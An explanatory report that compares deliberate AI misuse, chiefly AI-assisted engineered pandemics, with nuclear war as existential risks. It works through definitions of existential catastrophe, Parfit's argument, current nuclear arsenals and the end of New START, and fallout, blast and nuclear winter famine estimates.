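# AI misuse and nuclear weapons compared: what makes a risk existential

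## What makes a catastrophe existential

People could deliberately use nuclear weapons or artificial intelligence (AI) to harm the whole world. Many have feared nuclear war on that scale since 1945. A large exchange would destroy cities within hours, and soot from the fires might then darken and cool the Earth, an effect scientists call nuclear winter. AI misuse means people using an AI system to cause harm, and does not include a system acting against its users' wishes. The misuse that people most often compare with nuclear war is biological. A capable system might help a state, a group or a single person cause an engineered pandemic, a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that people have deliberately altered or made.

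Writers on both dangers use the word "existential", which means more than "very deadly". Suppose two events each kill four billion people at the outset, but the survivors of the first rebuild within a few centuries, while the survivors of the second dwindle until nobody remains. Only the second event has taken away humanity's future. Estimating how many people a nuclear war or an AI-assisted pandemic would kill is therefore not enough to establish whether humanity could recover. Convergence Analysis, a research group, complains in a post on terminology that people treat "existential" and "global catastrophic" as interchangeable, and that they call events existential when they are far less severe than that.

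### The two thresholds

Global catastrophe is a lower threshold than existential catastrophe. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the term loosely for anything that seriously damages human well-being across the world. A disaster that kills 10,000 people or costs $10 billion, such as a major earthquake, does not qualify, but one that kills 10 million people or costs $10 trillion does, even if some region of the world is unaffected. They deliberately leave the cutoff between these figures vague. Humanity has survived many global catastrophes by this standard. Their partial list includes the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the 1918 influenza pandemic, both world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

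Taken literally, the upper marker covers too much. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US government, that cancer kills about 10 million people every year and cardiovascular disease more than 20 million. They infer that the definition covers new events, not ongoing causes of death, though they themselves would also include harms that build up slowly.

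Existential catastrophe is the higher threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in 2002 for outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the definition most people now cite: the premature extinction of such life or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. Toby Ord, another philosopher, shortened this in *The Precipice* (2020) to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential risk is the chance of such a catastrophe.

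Ord counts a permanent collapse as existential even if some minor kinds of flourishing continue or a remote chance of recovery remains. Convergence Analysis would make explicit that the loss need not be total by adding "the vast majority" of humanity's potential to the definition. Under that definition, an event that permanently destroyed a fifth of humanity's potential would be a terrible loss but not an existential catastrophe.

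Humanity could lose its future in three ways. The first is extinction, in which every human dies, either at once or because too few survive to continue the species. The second is unrecovered collapse, in which the world loses its states, industry and large-scale food supply, and the survivors never regain them. Collapse can also lead to extinction later. Willis and colleagues observe that a collapsed civilisation could no longer protect itself against threats such as an asteroid, and that the survivors might still have access to nuclear materials or dangerous pathogens. The third is a permanently bad order. The usual example is a global totalitarian regime that nobody can ever overthrow, under which many people might live badly for as long as the species lasts. The physical effects of a nuclear war or a pandemic would not create such an order, because someone would have to impose it on the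 survivors. Extinction and unrecovered collapse therefore matter most for comparing AI misuse with nuclear weapons.

### Decisions inside the definition

*Concepts of existential catastrophe*, by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), works through several questions that short definitions leave open. Human beings will die out at some point, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to be *premature* extinction. It also would not be a loss in itself if our descendants evolved into another species, so long as they were intelligent and sentient. But any definition based on extinction alone omits collapse and tyranny, so Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse.

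One could judge a catastrophe in hindsight, by whether the future actually lost most of its value. By that standard, a nuclear war followed by a full recovery 500 years later would not count as an existential catastrophe, though nobody alive in the first century after the war could have known this. The standard also gives odd results, as in Greaves's example of a person who helps a stranger across the road and, through a chain of unforeseeable accidents, brings about a world dictatorship a century later. The alternative is to use the evidence available beforehand and judge by expected value, which is the average value of all the futures that might follow, each weighted by its probability.

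With that in hand she can state the condition as an inequality. Write E for the expected value of humanity's future as things stand, E(C) for its expected value if event C occurs, and E(X) for its expected value if humanity goes extinct at once and painlessly. C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × (E − E(X)),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90% but finds 50% reasonable too.

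Suppose the future is worth 100, extinction would reduce that to 0, and a war wrecks civilisation. If the survivors have an 80% chance of recovering completely and otherwise achieve nothing of value, the expected value after the war is 80. The loss is 20, so the war is not existential whether α is 50% or 90%. With a 30% chance of recovery, the loss is 70, and the war is existential if α is 50% but not if it is 90%. With a 5% chance, the loss is 95, and the war is existential at both values. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the war and still disagree about whether it is existential, because they use different values of α.

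The phrase "if event C occurs" also needs clarifying. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly used AI to make itself permanent, and a population that learns of this years later. The discovery would lower anyone's estimate of how good the future will be, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. So she considers only what the event would *cause*, not what it would be evidence for.

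Greaves is sceptical of "potential", the word on which Bostrom and Ord both rely. If potential means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything destroys it. A world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not, but it would be strange to conclude that its arrival was not an existential catastrophe. If potential means how well things would go provided humanity always acted for the best, the definition excludes disasters that consist in people failing to do so. She concludes that the sensible reading is equivalent to expected value, with the added condition that the loss be permanent. Most of the literature still uses "potential", which is harmless if the word has this sense. A nuclear war or a pandemic could then be existential even if it left a faint hope of recovery.

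### The definitions in United States law

American lawmakers defined existential risk differently in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, limiting it to the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, across the world. A separate term, "catastrophic incident", covers disasters that overwhelm a particular area. These definitions are now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, *Domestic Security*. The Act also ordered the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess global catastrophic and existential risks, with a report due within a year and again every ten years.

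A nuclear war that permanently reduced the survivors to subsistence farming would be an existential catastrophe as Bostrom, Ord and Greaves define it, but the risk of such a war would be only a global catastrophic risk under the Act. Willis and colleagues narrow this gap in practice by studying collapse both as a result of global catastrophe and as a path to extinction. The U.S. Code gives a single list of examples of "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes nuclear war, severe pandemics and the intentional or accidental dangers of emerging technologies, but does not specify which threshold each one meets. An official who uses the statutory phrase to call nuclear war an existential threat is therefore not necessarily claiming that it could kill everyone.

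### The scale of deaths and survivors

It helps to put numbers on the range between a global catastrophe and extinction. The table assumes a world population of 8.2 billion.

| Share of humanity killed | Dead | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 million | 8.118 billion |
| 10% | 820 million | 7.38 billion |
| 50% | 4.1 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 7.38 billion | 820 million |
| 99.99% | 8.199 billion | 820,000 |

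Bostrom and Cirkovic count ten million deaths, about 0.12% of the world's people, as a global catastrophe. Even the mildest row is eight times as deadly, so every row describes a global catastrophe, but none describes extinction.

Towards the bottom of the table, the number of dead becomes a poor measure of how close humanity is to extinction. Between 90% and 99.99%, the death toll rises by only a ninth, while the number of survivors falls a thousandfold. If the 820,000 survivors at 99.99% were scattered over every continent, many would live in groups too small to keep much running. Willis and colleagues note that some researchers count humanity as extinct once fewer than 5,000 people remain, which would mean that about 99.99994% of the same starting population had died.

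### Parfit's comparison

Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, gave the best-known reason for caring so much about the difference between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone. In a 1984 passage that Bostrom quotes at length, Parfit asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills all of them. He believes that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thinks the difference between 99% and 100% is very much greater.

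This is clearly false if we count only deaths. With today's population, going from peace to the 99% war kills 8.118 billion people, and going from there to 100% kills another 82 million. But Parfit is thinking of the future. The Earth should stay habitable for at least a billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of human history is still to come if the 82 million survivors rebuild, and none of it will happen if they die too. Bostrom roughly estimates that future at 10^16 lives, assuming one billion people alive at any time for one billion years, each living about a century. That is more than a million times the number of people now living, and his estimates are far higher if humans settle space.

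A reasonable person can reject some of the argument's premises. One is that lives which never begin count as a loss. Greaves notes that it is less clear what "person-affecting" views, which tie the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people, imply about extinction. Another premise is that future lives would be good on balance. People who give strong priority to preventing suffering may doubt this, as may those who are concerned about how humans treat other animals. The argument also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would have recovered, a factual premise that bears directly on nuclear war. If the 82 million survivors would never have rebuilt, the 99% war has already destroyed most of what Parfit wanted to protect, and the largest difference in value lies at a lower death toll, where recovery stops being likely.

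A simpler reply is that present deaths are reason enough to act. People don't need a theory about the distant future to want to prevent a war or an outbreak that would kill 820 million people, or 82 million. This reply is more persuasive in light of Bostrom's calculation that lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Someone who distrusts such calculations can leave them out and still have an overwhelming case for prevention, but they lose a reason to treat extinction as a separate category. This would matter in a choice between preventing a likelier disaster that kills hundreds of millions and a less likely one that might kill everybody. Someone counting only present lives would multiply deaths by probability and prevent the disaster with the higher expected toll. For a follower of Parfit, the small chance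 of killing everybody could outweigh all other considerations.

Intuition doesn't help much in settling this. Willis and colleagues cite the psychologist Paul Slovic, who found that people respond less and less to each equal increase in the size of a harm. If so, most of us would feel little difference between 99% and 100%, whether or not one exists.

### Objections to the category

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, thinks the whole category of existential risk does damage. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he argues that people have limited money, thought and worry, and that a list of exotic ways for the world to end takes these resources away from problems they could solve. He counts nuclear war among the threats that plainly deserve the effort. He objects to adding speculative dangers to the list, so his argument applies more strongly to AI misuse than to nuclear weapons.

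This concern has some merit, and the founders of the field saw it early. Willis and colleagues quote Bostrom and Cirkovic as saying it would be "perverse" for the study of possible catastrophes to draw attention away from actual ones. But Bostrom and Cirkovic also argue that the scarcity of attention is a reason to have the category, because people who look at dangers one at a time tend to fix on the one or two that have caught the public imagination, and only a comparison shows what they have neglected. They also warn against studying only dangers with good statistics, since that would exclude many of the largest. One of their examples is a serious terrorist attack with a biological agent, for which no rigorous method yields a probability. These arguments answer Pinker on whether to look at speculative threats at all, but they don't establish how much to spend on them.

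Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise a different objection from within the field. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the standard idea of existential risk rests on the contested values of a small, unrepresentative group of scholars who find a technologically advanced and very populous future attractive. Bostrom's scheme gives this argument fair support. He measures the loss against "technological maturity", a state in which humanity's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. If humans lived contentedly on Earth for a billion years without reaching that state, many people would call the outcome a success, but Bostrom would class it as "permanent stagnation", one of his four kinds of existential risk.

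The objection matters less for the cases compared here. Extinction by nuclear war or disease would involve the violent or painful deaths of billions of people, as would almost any route to worldwide collapse. People can consider that a disaster without wanting humanity to settle the galaxy. Greaves adds that even people who do not think premature extinction is very bad would probably find some concept of this kind useful for describing, for example, a permanent world tyranny. She is unsure whether a purely descriptive definition would be better. Cremer and Kemp themselves recommend studying how humanity might die out separately from the ethics of whether and why that would matter, which is good advice for comparing two physical dangers.

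### Four tests

Such a comparison depends mostly on four factual questions: how many people the harm reaches, what share of them it kills, how long it lasts, and whether the survivors can recover. The list is this report's own summary, though it draws partly on Bostrom and Cirkovic, who grade risks by scope, intensity and probability. It leaves out probability because it covers only what an event would do if it happened.

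The share of humanity a harm kills is the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those people who die. A harm that reaches 90% of humanity and kills half of those it reaches kills 45%, or 3.69 billion people. If a harm misses a tenth of humanity, at least 820 million people survive it, however deadly it is to everyone else. To leave only the 820,000 survivors in the last row of the table, a single harm would have to reach at least 99.99% of all people and kill at least 99.99% of those it reached.

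When several harms follow one another, the share of people who survive them all is the product of the shares who survive each one. If a war kills 10% of humanity and a famine then kills 60% of the remainder, 36% survive, or about 2.95 billion people. Duration matters mainly because a lasting harm can cause a second wave of deaths. People can live on stored food for a while, so a harm that passes quickly may spare those it did not strike directly, but one that outlasts the stores will eventually reach them.

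When people survive a global catastrophe, whether it is existential depends on whether civilisation can recover. This is also the hardest test to apply, because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed. Bostrom writes that even after a complete collapse of global civilisation, perhaps following a thermonuclear war, one might expect people to rebuild eventually, so anyone who claims the collapse would be permanent has to explain why.

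## The view that nuclear war is catastrophic but not existential

Nine countries held about 12,187 nuclear warheads at the beginning of 2026. Some analysts accept that a war fought with them could kill billions of people but deny that it would be existential. In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) thinks such a war could set civilisation back centuries, but he sees "no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the earth". In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, an essay on his own website, Ladish puts the chance of extinction below 1% for a full-scale war, in which major powers such as the United States, Russia and China use their complete arsenals. This estimate assumes that the war happens, so the chance that it both happens and causes extinction is much lower.

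### The arsenals in 2026

Only about a third of the world's nuclear warheads are deployed, meaning that they are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) count that has since been updated, separates these from warheads in storage and from about 2,400 that Russia, the United States and France have retired but not yet dismantled. The military stockpile consists of the deployed and stored warheads that armed forces hold for use, and the total inventory also includes the retired ones.

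| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The American figure for deployed warheads includes about 100 bombs at European bases. The FAS table shows no deployed warheads for India, but its world total implies 12. The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime* reports the same number from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

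Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook, give the same world totals and estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on high alert. The same researchers lead both counts, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. A better check comes from the commander of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads in its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400, which is a small difference for such a secret subject.

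The world's inventory peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, nearly six times today's number, and most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI expects the total to start rising too (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). China is expanding fastest, President Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March 2026, and North Korea has enough material for at least 30 more warheads.

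### The end of New START

The New START treaty limited part of these arsenals until February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010, and it allowed each to deploy up to 1,550 strategic (long-range) warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, according to the Kyiv Independent. Both countries exceed 1,550 in the table partly because Kristensen and colleagues also count the weapons at bomber bases.

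Russia suspended its implementation of New START in 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the treaty's main limits for one more year, without verification. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *The Aftermath* that President Trump told a journalist this sounded like a good idea. But his government never replied. Liang (2026) records in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving Russia and the United States with no legally binding limits on the strategic weapons they deploy.

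There was some informal restraint at first. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode by Lewis and Stein (2026), discusses a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* reports that a week after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said Russia would keep to its limits, depending on what the United States did. But when the six months were up, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the two governments were not holding any dialogue on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

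They also disagree about whose weapons a new treaty should cover. Washington wants to include China, which refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. Moscow wants to take account of the British and French arsenals, as VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reported in October. On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that they set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks.

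The end of New START does not change the argument about extinction much, because the treaty limited deployed weapons, not stockpiles. The United States and Russia can now take warheads out of storage and add them to missiles that have room for more. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, urges the Trump administration to do so, and SIPRI expects deployments to rise on both sides. Either country could then fire more warheads in the first hours of a war, but its stockpile would stay the same size until it built new warheads.

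### Burning air, fallout and ozone loss

People have feared that nuclear weapons could end human life since before the first nuclear test. In 1942, physicists including Edward Teller and Hans Bethe met at a seminar in Berkeley, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, and considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and if the explosion made nitrogen nuclei fuse and released enough energy to make nearby nuclei fuse too, the reaction might spread around the world and kill everything that breathes air. One bomb would have been enough to cause this, whatever the size of any country's arsenal.

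Teller and two colleagues calculated that such a reaction was virtually impossible. According to Scouras, these calculations served to justify the first test, Trinity, in 1945. Experience has answered this fear more decisively than any later one, because countries have since carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests, including tests of far more powerful hydrogen bombs, without igniting the atmosphere.

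The next fear was fallout, the radioactive debris that a nuclear explosion throws into the air and wind carries away. Before the bombings of Japan, few people had expected it to matter much. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957), some of the last people alive after a nuclear war wait in Melbourne for the fallout to drift south and kill them. Scouras credits the book and the film that followed with deepening public fear that fallout would poison the planet.

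The main answer is that fallout weakens quickly. A common rule of thumb is that radiation falls tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. If people in the open would receive 100 rads (a unit of radiation dose) an hour one hour after an explosion, they would receive about 10 an hour after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. A dose of about 400 rads kills half the people who receive it. Debris that rises high enough to travel between hemispheres usually comes down after the lethal period has passed, so the people of Melbourne would probably have lived.

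Ladish also asks whether an attacker could kill everyone with fallout. He assumes 14,000 warheads, an older count, with a yield of one megaton each (the force of a million tonnes of TNT). He also assumes that they all explode at ground level, which creates the most fallout. One such explosion would expose about 8,000 square kilometres to more than 100 rads an hour, so all of them would cover 112 million square kilometres. Ladish compares this with 510 million square kilometres of land, but that is the area of the Earth's whole surface, including oceans. Land covers only about 149 million square kilometres, so on his assumptions the fallout could cover three-quarters of it. This weakens his claim that there are too few weapons.

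His other reasons are better. He thinks the average warhead is closer to a tenth of a megaton, and smaller explosions contaminate much less ground. Military planners usually reserve ground-level explosions for hardened targets such as missile silos. They prefer explosions in the air for cities, since these spread the blast further and leave little lethal fallout. Fallout carried by the wind would also miss some places, and people elsewhere could survive by sheltering behind earth or concrete for a few weeks.

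Ladish considers two ways the contamination might last longer. Attacks on nuclear power stations could spread long-lived radioactive material, but he expects it to travel a few hundred kilometres at most. States could also design weapons whose fallout stays dangerous for months or years. He thinks enough of these weapons to cover the Earth would cost as much as the largest existing arsenals and have no military use.

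By the 1970s scientists understood fallout better and had turned their attention to the ozone layer, which shields life from much of the Sun's ultraviolet light. Nuclear fireballs turn some of the air into nitrogen oxides, which destroy ozone if they rise high enough. Jonathan Schell made this danger famous in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), where he imagined the United States after a nuclear war as "a republic of insects and grass". He thought it would be a misrepresentation either to call extinction certain or to rule it out.

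Scouras includes ozone loss among the mistaken arguments for extinction, but he answers it less fully than the first two. Ozone loss could spread around the world, so distance from the war would not protect people from ultraviolet light as it would from blast. But they could cover their skin and stay indoors during the day. The greater threat would be to crops and marine life, and people would then die mainly of hunger. Anyone arguing that ozone loss would cause extinction would have to show that the survivors could not find enough food anywhere.

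### Direct blast and the trouble with counting warheads

Nuclear weapons could not kill everyone by blast alone. Ladish calculates that a one-megaton explosion knocks down most houses over about 155 square kilometres, and he assumes that everyone in that area dies, although many would survive. At that rate, 14,000 such warheads would destroy 2.17 million square kilometres, about 250 times the area of metropolitan New York. He compares this with 10.2 million square kilometres of urban land, but that figure is 2% of the Earth's whole surface, including oceans. Two percent of the land alone is about 3 million square kilometres, so the margin is much narrower than he thought.

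The gap widens again with more realistic numbers. The area a blast destroys grows more slowly than the yield, roughly as yield to the power of two-thirds, so a 100-kiloton warhead destroys about 33 square kilometres. If all 9,745 warheads in today's stockpiles were that size and their blasts didn't overlap, they could destroy about 325,000 square kilometres, or about 11% of the world's urban land and 0.2% of all its land.

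These areas are a poor guide to how many people would die, because more than half of humanity lives on the small share of land that is urban. Counting deaths per kiloton is even more misleading. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons and, by a common estimate, had killed 140,000 people by the end of 1945. At the same rate per kiloton, today's stockpiles would kill 9.1 billion people, more than are alive, if the average warhead is 100 kilotons.

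Part of the mistake is assuming that deaths rise in proportion to yield. A 100-kiloton warhead has nearly seven times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb but destroys only about three and a half times the area. Correcting for this alone lowers the toll to 4.8 billion. For the same reason, adding up megatons is a poor way to compare arsenals. Ten 100-kiloton warheads can destroy twice the area that a single one-megaton warhead can.

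Even the figure of 4.8 billion holds only if every warhead hits a different city centre as crowded as Hiroshima's, before anyone there has died. In a real war, many warheads would fall close together on military targets. China has put hundreds of missiles in three large silo fields, and an enemy trying to destroy them would have to aim many warheads at places where few people live. Several warheads might also hit the same large city, and the later ones would kill fewer people because many would already be dead.

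Many warheads would probably never reach a target. Nearly 60% of the stockpile is in storage, and an enemy could destroy some of those warheads before they were moved to missiles or aircraft. Others would be lost on the ground, fail in flight or remain unused because a government held them back or the war ended. The 4,012 deployed warheads are therefore a better guide to the size of the first exchange than the total inventory, although a long war could draw on the reserves.

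The location of the targets matters more than any of this. Ladish points out that nuclear states threaten only one or several countries at a time, and he expects Africa, South America and Australia to escape direct attack even if NATO, Russia and China all went to war. Australia is a doubtful example because it is an American ally. But Africa and South America together have close to two billion people. Even if everyone else died, the survivors there would outnumber the world's population in 1900.

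A nuclear winter could starve people far from any target. Ladish considers this the only remotely plausible route to extinction with existing weapons, but he still expects some groups to survive it.

### How far the argument reaches

Scouras claims more certainty than the history he describes can support. He suggests that some people exaggerate the danger to promote disarmament. Some may, but that does not show that extinction is impossible. He is right that the earlier predictions have fared badly, but over the same period scientists repeatedly discovered worldwide effects they had overlooked. They did not describe nuclear winter until the 1980s, nearly forty years after Hiroshima. Ladish takes this as a warning that other effects may remain unknown, especially since nuclear tests took place in very different conditions from a war. His "below 1%" allows for such surprises and is easier to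 defend than "no credible scenario".

A risk just below 1% would also be very large. If a full-scale war had a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion people, the expected death toll from extinction alone would be 82 million, before counting deaths in the far likelier outcomes where some people survive. Anyone who shares Parfit's concern for future generations would give the risk of extinction much more weight.

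The argument also depends on current arsenals, and Ladish says that extinction could become more likely if states deployed many more warheads or changed their design. The growth currently expected is too small to make much difference. If China reached 1,000 warheads by 2030, as the US Department of Defense has projected, the increase would add about 4% to the world's stockpile.

A return to Cold War numbers would be more serious. On Ladish's assumptions about fallout, the 70,300 warheads of 1986 could have contaminated 562 million square kilometres, more than the whole surface of the Earth. This does not show that everyone would have died, because areas of fallout would have overlapped and few of those warheads had a yield as large as a megaton. But the case for survival would have depended on how countries used the weapons, where the wind blew and how many people found shelter, and no longer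 on there being too few weapons. Weapons built to produce lasting fallout could weaken that case further, because a few weeks in a shelter would not be enough.

Scouras and Ladish both ask whether humans would survive as a species. Ord and Greaves also count the loss of humanity's future as existential, so a war from which civilisation never recovered would qualify even if Scouras is right that humans would repopulate the Earth. Scouras writes that a war might set civilisation back centuries, which assumes that it would eventually recover. The limits of blast and fallout are good evidence that many people would survive the attacks, but not that they could rebuild.

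## The view that nuclear war could end civilisation

Blast and fallout would not reach most of the world's people, but since the 1980s a group of climate scientists has argued that hunger would kill many more people than the explosions, including people in countries far from the war. Carl Sagan, an astronomer at Cornell University, was the best known of the scientists who introduced the idea of nuclear winter in 1983. Brian Toon, now at the University of Colorado, worked with Sagan and has since continued the research with Alan Robock, Lili Xia and others at Rutgers University.

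In *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), CISAC's announcement of a lecture at Stanford University, Toon compares the ways a nuclear war could kill people. Explosions in populated areas could kill hundreds of millions, about ten times as many as fallout could. Environmental changes and the breakdown of society could then kill about ten times as many as the explosions, which would be close to everyone alive. Toon also notes that estimates of the death toll range from zero to everyone on Earth, so his figures are possibilities and not a forecast.

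Sagan concluded that even if the United States burned the cities of the Soviet bloc and suffered little retaliation, the smoke could threaten America's own survival (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Civilian scientists now call this "self-assured destruction". This danger gives every nuclear state a reason not to strike first, but only if its leaders believe the predictions about smoke.

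Steven Starr, a senior scientist at Physicians for Social Responsibility, goes further in the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, writing that nuclear winter would starve most humans and large animals in a mass extinction like the one that wiped out the dinosaurs. The smoke would block up to 70% of sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35% in the Southern. For one to three years, temperatures would fall below freezing every day in the main farming regions of North America and Eurasia.

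Yet Starr considers it debatable whether this could cause human extinction, and he sees no need for an "unwinnable academic debate" about whether anyone would survive. Whether people survive does affect whether the war would be existential, however, and the best-known estimate of the famine implies more survivors than Starr's description suggests.

### From burning cities to hunger

The argument depends on a chain of events that starts with the targets. A warhead that explodes over a missile silo in open country may set fire to very little, while the same warhead over a city can ignite materials kilometres away. The blast wave puts out some of these fires but starts others in the buildings it wrecks. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, describes how the fires may then develop. If there is enough fuel and the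 weather is favourable, separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a powerful rising column of hot air. Where there is less fuel, the wind may drive a line of flame across the city instead.

The fires turn some of their fuel into soot, or black carbon, which absorbs sunlight strongly. How long the soot lasts depends on how high it rises. In the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and snow remove most particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the rain and its air mixes little vertically, so soot can stay there for years. Soot heated by sunlight also warms the air around it, and the rising air carries the soot higher.

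Estimates of how long the soot would stay in the atmosphere differ. *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* gives an e-folding time of 8.7 years, so about 37% of the soot would remain after 8.7 years and half after six. Earlier studies estimated 4 to 6.5 years. On either estimate, the soot would last many times longer than the world's food stores.

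Once in the stratosphere, soot spreads around the world and blocks sunlight. The land cools within weeks, less rain falls, and harvests shrink or fail. When stored food runs out, people starve unless they can import food or produce it in some other way.

The steps up to this point multiply. The mass of soot that reaches the stratosphere, S, is

S = N × A × F × B × E × L,

where

- N is the number of warheads that start large fires,
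- A is the area that each one sets on fire,
- F is the amount of fuel in each square kilometre,
- B is the share of that fuel that burns,
- E is the soot from each tonne of burned fuel, and
- L is the share of the soot that rises above the rain.

Scientists' usual figure for this soot in a full-scale war between the United States and Russia is 150 teragrams (Tg), or 150 million tonnes. If they have the number of warheads right, but the amount of fuel, the share that burns and the share of soot that rises are each half what they assumed, these three modest errors would together reduce the total by seven-eighths, to about 19 Tg (150 × ½ × ½ × ½ = 18.75).

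Errors in the other direction would multiply too, although the shares that burn and rise cannot exceed 100%. The factors also affect one another. A fire with more fuel can send its smoke higher, so researchers who overestimate the fuel in a city will probably also overestimate the share of soot that rises.

### Two billion and five billion deaths

Xia and nine colleagues, including Robock and Toon, published the best-known estimate of the famine in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. They used a climate model to calculate how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 Tg, would change temperature, rainfall and sunlight. They put these changes into models of fisheries and of four main crops (maize, rice, soybeans and wheat) to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

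Five of the scenarios are wars between India and Pakistan. The largest scenario is a war in which the United States and its allies fight Russia, and cities in China are also attacked. The last column of the table gives the number of people who would starve by the end of the second year.

| Soot | Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Deaths from the explosions | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
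| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion |

Xia and colleagues conclude that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than five billion. In every scenario, hunger kills at least nine times as many people as the explosions. The effect on the climate depends on the amount of soot, not on who fought the war. The earlier example's 19 Tg of soot is slightly more than the 16 Tg row, so about a billion people would go without food instead of 5.3 billion.

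With 150 Tg of soot, the air over farmland cools by as much as 14.8 °C, and three to four years after the war the four crops yield about 90% fewer calories. With 5 Tg, the cooling peaks at 1.5 °C and the crops yield 7% fewer calories on average over the first five years. Even that drop would be larger than any in the United Nations' food records, which begin in 1961. Fish catches fall less than harvests, but the sea supplies too few calories to replace those lost from crops.

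The death tolls also depend on how people react. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop exporting food when their harvests fail and live on what they produce, and that people eat all the stored food in the first year. In the scenarios in the table, people eat half the grain that would otherwise go to farm animals. Each country then gives as many people as possible 1,911 kilocalories a day, the minimum they need to survive, and everyone else nothing. Farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody makes food on a large scale from sources such as seaweed or bacteria.

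On these assumptions, about 1.36 billion of the study's 6.7 billion people (the 2010 population) would survive the worst war. If households also stopped wasting food, 1.62 billion would survive. Subtracting the 360 million people killed by the explosions would count most of those deaths twice, because most of the victims live in countries where almost everyone would otherwise starve. Food supplies fall by about 99% in the United States, Russia, China and France, and the remaining food would feed roughly the same number of people regardless of who died in the explosions.

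If one in five of today's 8.2 billion people survived, about 1.64 billion would be left, roughly as many as were alive in 1900. Australia would fare best because, in the model, cooler weather either improves its wheat growth or reduces it only slightly. New Zealand would also suffer less than most countries. The study supports Starr's claim that most humans would die, but not his claim that there would be no food for a decade. Such a famine would be a far worse global catastrophe than any in history, but whether it was existential would depend on what happened to the survivors.

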